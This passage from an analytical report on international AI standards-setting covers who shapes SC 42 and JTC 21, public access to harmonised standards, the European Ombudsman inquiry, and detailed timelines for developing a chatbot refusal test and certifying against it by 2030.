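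Poorer countries benefit less from these arrangements. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) recorded 25 P-members at its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo. Nigeria and South Africa were the only P-members from Africa, and Brazil, the host, was the only one from Latin America. A refusal test drafted without East African experts might well omit Swahili, and the drafters would probably not notice.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. They recommend making evaluation tools and standard methods available to more countries. That would help countries use a test, but to influence what it contains, they would also need experts with time and travel money.

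### Value judgements in technical language

Someone has to decide how many dangerous answers a chatbot may give, or how much more often a screening program may wrongly reject women than men. These decisions are political, even when a standard expresses them as percentages. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded in 2023 that the AI Act and its standards were unlikely to settle the hardest legal and political questions that the Act's requirements raise.

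Defenders of the system reply that standards need consensus, that anyone can comment on a European draft during the public enquiry, and that the Commission reviews the result. Most of these safeguards come late. When outsiders comment at the enquiry stage, a test's basic design is already settled, and JTC 21's accelerated procedure leaves even less room for changes.

A committee that works by consensus can also overlook a value judgement that all its members take for granted. SC 42's standards use a definition of risk that would let a company weigh harm to people's rights against opportunity and profit. According to an expert who sat on both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law about fundamental rights.

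Karen Yeung, a law professor quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, wants the Commission to write common specifications through a more open process that would give the public a bigger say in the limits. The Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

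### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies sell most of their texts, and the income helps pay for their work. For a voluntary standard, this is much like selling a textbook. Charging for a standard is harder to justify when following it gives a company legal protection, because people affected by the company's AI may want to check what the text requires.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that this creates an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

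The Commission now accepts that it must disclose such standards on request, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. It had cited no standard for the AI Act when it explained this in February 2026, but it cited EN 18286 in October. By the Commission's own reasoning, the public should now be able to get that standard for free. The ruling still does not cover the drafts on accuracy and robustness, where a test might appear.

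ISO and IEC sued the Commission in late 2024 over free access to European standards based on their texts. They have reason to worry, because a text that is free in Europe is hard to sell elsewhere. It is also unclear whether companies and citizens who can read a European standard for free would still have to buy an ISO test that the standard merely refers to.

If sales fell sharply, standards bodies would need more money from governments or from members' fees. Relying on fees could make the other problem worse, since large companies can pay them most easily. A few key texts could be free without much lost revenue, and SC 42 supported a request in 2023 to make its terminology standard free.

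### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft harmonised standards, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

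Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had told the Observatory that it wasn't responsible for the technical content of standards. Anjinho asked how this fitted with a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Justice expected the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

In its reply, the Commission acknowledged that it plays a central role before, during and after the drafting, but said that it could not interfere with the technical substance. It also didn't know whom the experts worked for, because the online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings. The Commission argued that the expert group rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

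That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but the Observatory had mostly asked for them to be disclosed. On disclosure, the Commission relied mainly on the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC and their status as private organisations.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wasn't satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the 2024 ruling covered finished standards but did not settle whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

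The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with keeping the standards bodies accountable, reviewing the substance of their work and trying to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions, but she can't enforce these. The experts' affiliations will therefore probably stay private unless CEN and CENELEC decide to disclose them or a court rules on the question she raised in April.

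### What the Americans, Chinese and Europeans have sought

American companies wanted Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act, according to an expert who sat on both the international committee, SC 42, and the European one, JTC 21. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 could have used one system everywhere. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard in SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The dispute delayed the European work by more than a year, and JTC 21 then went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act.

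European participants have mainly sought standards that match their law by setting requirements for products and addressing people's rights. Some also wanted a forum of their own. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. JTC 21 didn't entirely solve that problem. One of its experts recalled meetings where no one else was European.

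China's government treats standards as part of its industrial policy. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), a report by a European standards expert posted to China, counts 344 planned Chinese AI standards, up from 280 six months earlier. More than 100 experts from the Chinese national committee have registered in SC 42. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* reports that an industry ministry official called for "rapid, superior, and robust" standards to support the use of AI across the economy. A large set of national standards gives Chinese experts finished text to offer when an international group starts drafting a new standard.

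### Who gains from a threshold

A strict threshold for the refusal test would protect the public best if the test was sound, and it would also suit large developers. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests in each of 20 languages, a company needs 5,980 trials without a failure. For 99.9%, it needs 59,900. If people spend two minutes checking each reply, the work grows from about 200 hours to about 2,000, roughly a year's work for one person. The cost would matter far more to a start-up with six employees than to Microsoft. The start-up may also rent its model from a larger company and have little control over how often the model refuses.

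A vague threshold, such as "an appropriate refusal rate", lets each company argue that its present rate is appropriate. This benefits companies with weak products and consultants who explain what the phrase means, at the expense of regulators and injured customers, who have to prove that a particular rate was too low. The European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards offers some defence against this, because it calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

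If a standard sets no threshold, a multinational can run one test and report the result to every government, while each government sets its own limit. This is convenient for the company, but it also leaves the choice of limit, which is a value judgement, to people whom voters can remove. Certifiers and laboratories can still sell the test, without the risk of a pass mark so high that nobody applies.

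The expert who sat on both committees blames lobbying for the shortage of firm requirements in SC 42's standards, since requirements cost companies money. That is plausible, but immature methods would produce the same shortage. For example, the project on testing generative AI plans to set no minimum number of prompts, even though its sponsor was Singapore's authorities rather than a company.

A better sign of capture would be a precise pass mark combined with a loose test method. If the standard required a model to refuse 99% of test requests but let each developer choose the requests, a company could pass with 1,000 that are easy to refuse and advertise the score. Public-interest groups with time to contest only one clause should probably choose the one on how to select the requests, because a parliament can add a pass mark to a good test later, but few could repair a bad test.

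## How long does it take in practice, and does 2030 leave enough time?

If Britain's standards body proposed the refusal test for chatbots in January 2027, four years would remain until the end of 2030. In that time, SC 42 would have to write and approve the test, someone would have to build a certification scheme around it, and a laboratory would have to show that it could run the test. ISO's rules limit how long SC 42 may take, but the dates of earlier AI projects are a better guide to the time it would actually need.

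### Six projects

The table covers the management system standard (42001), the rules for bodies that certify against it (42006), the guidance on certification schemes for AI systems (42007) and three parts of the series on testing AI (42119). Times in the last column run from the day SC 42 registered the project, which comes after the vote on the proposal. A dash means the public records have no date.

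| Project | Start | Committee draft | Vote on the text | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42001 | Registered 26 August 2020 | By September 2021 | Enquiry draft November 2022, final vote October–December 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 40 |
| 42006 | — | — | Passed enquiry by October 2024 | 7 July 2025 | Probably under 34 |
| 42007 | Proposal vote June–September 2024 | November 2025 | Enquiry stage from June 2026 | Expected late 2027 | Unfinished |
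| 42119-2 | Registered 21 February 2022 | — | Ballot draft May 2025 | November 2025 | 45 |
| 42119-3 | Registered 10 November 2022 | — | July–September 2025, second draft February 2026 | No sign by early December 2026 | 49 so far |
| 42119-8 | Approved by mid-2026 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Just begun |

ISO/IEC 42001 took about 40 months to go from registration, as dated in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021), to publication (ISO/IEC, 2023). It was due exactly three years after registration and was published less than four months late. Most of that time was spent writing the text. The British copy of the enquiry draft, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001* (2022), is dated 14 November 2022, so about 27 of the 40 months had passed before the national bodies voted on it.

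The start date of 42006 is less certain. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) doesn't list 42006 among its projects, so SC 42 probably registered it after September 2022. ISO/IEC (2025) published it in July 2025, about nine months after the draft passed its enquiry vote.

Only 42001 and 42119-2 have known start and end dates. Their median duration is 42.5 months, but two cases are weak evidence of how long development usually takes.

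### A slightly larger sample

SC 42's business plans and ISO's catalogue give dates for eight more standards and specifications.

| Document | Type | Approved | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213, classification performance | Technical Specification | July 2020 | October 2022 | 27 |
| 25059, quality model | International Standard | May 2020 | June 2023 | 37 |
| 24029-2, formal methods for robustness | International Standard | June 2020 | August 2023 | 38 |
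| 42001, management systems | International Standard | August 2020 | December 2023 | 40 |
| 38507, governance of AI use | International Standard | November 2018 | April 2022 | 41 |
| TS 42119-2, overview of testing | Technical Specification | February 2022 | November 2025 | 45 |
| 5259-2, data quality measures | International Standard | January 2021 | November 2024 | 46 |
| 23053, framework for machine learning | International Standard | April 2018 | June 2022 | 50 |
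| 22989, concepts and terminology | International Standard | April 2018 | July 2022 | 51 |
| TS 6254, explainability | Technical Specification | February 2021 | September 2025 | 55 |

These ten projects took 27 to 55 months, with a median of 43. For the seven International Standards, the median was 41. The Technical Specifications include both the quickest project and the slowest, so skipping the enquiry vote doesn't reliably save time. Technical Reports can be much faster, and SC 42 finished one on trustworthiness in 19 months. However, Technical Reports can't contain requirements.

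The sample is only ten projects. It also excludes unfinished projects, including stalled ones, so the true median is probably higher than 43 months.

All ten projects also ran under the old rules, whereas a project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage. ISO/IEC (2025) released the ballot draft of 42119-2 after 39 months, so ISO would probably have cancelled the project under the present limit. The new deadline may make committees work faster, or ISO may just cancel slow projects. Nobody can tell yet, because the rules took effect only in October.

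SC 42's workload has also more than doubled. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports 61 active projects, up from 29 three years earlier. SC 42 published 26 documents in those three years, or fewer than nine a year, and at that rate the active projects would take about seven years to finish. Projects run in parallel, and SC 42 now has more than 800 experts, so a new proposal wouldn't have to wait for those projects to finish. But it would compete for the few people who understand AI testing.

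A determined sponsor can move its project ahead of documents already planned. As of September 2025, the group on AI testing had reserved the number 42119-8 for a document on systems that keep learning after release, which it expected to be more than five years away. By mid-2026, SC 42 had given the number to Singapore's project on generative AI instead.

### The draft that went back

The group that SC 42 shares with the software engineering subcommittee started with two projects, TS 29119-11 on testing and TS 17847 on verification and validation analysis. These projects later became Parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series.

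The proposal for TS 17847 was in the catalogue by 15 July 2022, and ISO/IEC (2022) registered the project on 10 November. The experts took until July 2025 to produce a final draft. National bodies voted on it for eight weeks, from 18 July to 12 September. In October, ISO/IEC recorded that the draft had gone back to the committee.

There seems to be no public explanation. Fewer than two-thirds of the voting countries may have approved the draft, or it may have passed with comments that called for large changes. The draft seems to have been rushed to a vote, since its introduction misnumbers three of its clauses, but those errors alone would hardly have stopped it.

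ISO/IEC registered a second draft of the specification for approval on 6 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). ANSI's shop still offered that draft in August, and BSI's website still listed the project as a draft in November. Such listings can be out of date, but the specification is probably still unpublished more than four years after ISO/IEC registered the project.

The second draft was registered 21 weeks after the first ballot ended. Another eight-week ballot brings the minimum delay from the setback to 29 weeks, or nearly seven months. The actual delay is already longer. Part 2 was published about six months after its ballot draft was released, and at that pace Part 3 would have come out in January 2026.

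Part 3 only gives guidance, so no company could fail it. A refusal test that set requirements would give companies much more to object to, so its proposers should plan for at least one failed ballot.

### A project that has kept to its plan

SC 42 has closely followed the timetable proposed for 42007 in 2024. The proposal scheduled a committee draft for 30 October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and consultation on one opened three weeks after that date (ISO/IEC, 2025). The target for submitting the enquiry draft was 31 July 2026, and ISO's catalogue already listed the project at the enquiry stage in mid-June.

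Publication may slip from the original target of 30 July 2027, since DAkkS, whose employee leads the project, expects it in late 2027. That would still be fast, about three and a half years after the proposal vote began.

The example suggests that SC 42 can meet a deadline. However, 42007 leaves the tests and pass marks to scheme owners, so the committee has avoided the hardest arguments.

### From published standard to first certificate

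Companies got certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 fairly quickly. AWS announced its certificate 11 months after the standard was published, and some companies may have been earlier. The 2024 proposal for 42007 described certification as "well underway" six months after 42001 was published, though it gave no examples and didn't distinguish accredited certificates from others.

The rules for certifiers came out almost 19 months after 42001, even though ISO/IEC had proposed them while 42001 was still in draft.

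ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a closer precedent for the refusal test than a management system standard, whose audits need no laboratory. It sets out how to test whether a biometric system, such as the face recognition on a phone, accepts fakes, but it sets no pass mark. Testers present photographs, masks or artificial fingerprints and record how often the system accepts each kind and how often it rejects genuine users.

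ISO and IEC published the standard in September 2017. NIST had already referred to it that June in its digital identity guidelines, and had added its own threshold that systems should stop at least 90% of attacks of each relevant type. In 2018, iBeta, an American laboratory accredited through NIST's programme, was testing products against the standard. FaceTec, which makes face recognition software, announced that summer that it had passed.

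The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, launched a certification programme for biometric components in September 2018. It used the ISO/IEC method but set its own limits on errors. Samsung announced the first certified component, the fingerprint reader in its Galaxy S10, in February 2019, about 17 months after the standard came out.

The wait was 11 months for a management system certificate and about 17 months for a product certificate based on a test. The biometric test had advantages that a test of AI agents would lack. Laboratories had tested fingerprint and face recognition for years, anyone could see whether a mask had fooled the camera, and phone makers wanted the certificate.

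ISO and IEC didn't publish a second edition of the standard until January 2023. Meanwhile, attackers had learned to bypass the camera and feed fake video directly into the software. The standard doesn't cover that, and CEN published a separate specification for it only in 2024. Methods of attacking chatbots are unlikely to stay the same for seven years while a committee updates a standard.

### Counting back from the end of 2030

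The following timetables assume that "by 2030" means 31 December 2030, and that the goal is a first accredited certificate rather than just a published document. They use these figures:

- The proposal takes four months, as it did for TS 17847.
- An International Standard takes 41 months from registration to publication, the median above, or 37 if it matches the quickest.
- A Technical Specification takes 27 months if it matches TS 4213. Under the present rules it can take about 39 at most: 36 to reach the approval stage, and about three for the ballot and publication.
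- The first certificate follows 12 months after publication, or six if the scheme and the laboratory are nearly ready by then.
- A scheme built on existing documents takes 24 months, half of it for writing and trying out the rules and half for accreditation and the first assessments. This is a guess, since there is no good record of how long it takes.
- A failed ballot costs seven months.

None of the figures includes preliminary work before the proposal, or a pause while laboratories compare their results.

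| Case | Months needed | Latest start | Latest start with one failed ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New International Standard, median pace | 4 + 41 + 12 = 57 | End of March 2026 | End of August 2025 |
| New International Standard, quickest pace, scheme nearly ready | 4 + 37 + 6 = 47 | End of January 2027 | End of June 2026 |
| New Technical Specification, slowest pace allowed | 4 + 39 + 12 = 55 | End of May 2026 | End of October 2025 |
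| New Technical Specification, pace of TS 4213 | 4 + 27 + 12 = 43 | End of May 2027 | End of October 2026 |
| Scheme built on existing documents and drafts | 24 | End of December 2028 | No change |

#### A new International Standard

At the median pace, a refusal test proposed at the start of January 2027 would become an International Standard around October 2030, three months before the end-of-2030 deadline. A company could get the first certificate about a year later, nine months after the deadline.

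A certificate could be issued in time only if SC 42 matched the pace of its quickest International Standard and the scheme owner finished most of the work in advance. Even then, it would arrive at the start of December 2030. One failed ballot, or one long argument about what counts as a refusal, would make it miss the deadline.

#### A Technical Specification

A Technical Specification has a better chance, but only if SC 42 works unusually fast. At the pace of TS 4213, SC 42 would publish the test around August 2029, and the first certificate would follow in August 2030. A refusal test will probably take longer to agree on, because TS 4213 deals with measuring how often a classifier is right, which statisticians understood long before SC 42 existed.

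Even this case leaves only five months of slack. Either a failed ballot or a seven-month pause to let laboratories compare results would delay the certificate to about March 2031. If certification took 17 months, as it did for biometrics, no slack would remain.

Singapore's project, 42119-8, has a head start of roughly a year. Its registration date isn't public, but SC 42 was considering it in April 2026. If the 36-month limit runs from about then, the specification has to reach its ballot by spring 2029 and would be published that summer. A certificate could follow in summer 2030, but only if a scheme owner had set the sample sizes and pass marks that the planned specification leaves out.

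#### A scheme built on documents already in draft

A scheme owner who doesn't insist on a new ISO test has much more time. The overview of AI testing and the standard on formal methods for robustness are already available. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) suggests that the standard on statistical methods for robustness reached the enquiry stage in early 2026. If it takes 13 months to go from enquiry draft to publication, as 42001 did, it will be published around March 2027. ISO/IEC (2025) planned the European edition of the revised ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to schemes, for the same month.

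The owner could start from the drafts in January 2027 and have a first certificate in early 2029. Waiting for 42007 to come out at the end of 2027 would push the certificate to the end of 2029, which still leaves a year to fix mistakes.

Waiting for every related document would be a mistake. SC 42's proposed standard on describing the AI system under assessment, 26741, was at the proposal vote in July 2026. Even if SC 42 registered it soon afterwards, at the median pace it would be published only around the start of 2030. The scheme owner can write a good enough template in the meantime.

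Of the three cases, only this one can't be seriously delayed by a failed ballot, because the scheme owner can copy what it needs from a draft into the scheme's own rules if ISO and IEC give permission. But this route suits a chatbot less well than a small neural network that monitors a machine, because the owner would have to write its own refusal test for the chatbot. The certificate could truthfully mention ISO/IEC documents, and customers might wrongly conclude that ISO had approved the test.

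### Which steps can overlap

Much of the year between publication and the first certificate is avoidable. A scheme owner can draft rules on updates, sampling and complaints while SC 42 is still debating the test. Laboratories can practise on the enquiry draft, which anyone can buy, and accreditation bodies can train assessors. Planning for certification can start before the project exists, as it did for ISO/IEC 42001, whose original proposal mentioned certification as a use of the standard.

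A laboratory that trains its staff on a draft standard may have to redo much of the work if the final text changes the method. For example, the draft might require 1,000 trials with one kind of grading, while the final text requires five attempts at each of 2,000 requests with another. The risk is smaller after the enquiry vote, when large changes are less common. Some steps can't overlap. National bodies need a written text before they can vote, and a laboratory can't prove that it follows the final method until the standard is finished.

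European adoption can overlap with international development, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it came afterwards. The Slovenian edition, CEN's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), came out in May 2026, about 29 months after the international one. The public enquiry on CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) opened 13 months after ISO and IEC published the text. If a refusal test were published internationally in October 2030 and took as long as 42001, it would become a European standard in 2033. The revision of ISO/IEC 17067 avoids this delay because the international and European drafts went out for enquiry together. Proposers who want European recognition should ask for simultaneous enquiries at the outset.

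### If the deadline is the start of 2030

Some people use "by 2030" to mean before 1 January 2030, which makes every latest starting date a year earlier. Even in the quickest case, the deadline for proposing a new International Standard would then have been January 2026, and the deadline for a Technical Specification May 2026, both of which have passed.

SC 42 could still publish a Technical Specification by then if it matched its fastest time of 27 months, but there would not yet be a certificate based on it. Singapore's project could lead to a certificate before 2030 only if SC 42 published the text by the end of 2028, about 32 months after April 2026. Of the ten projects in the sample, only TS 4213 was that quick.

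A scheme built on existing documents would still be possible by 2030 if work started by the end of 2027. A scheme owner who waited for the published edition of 42007 would have no room for delay.
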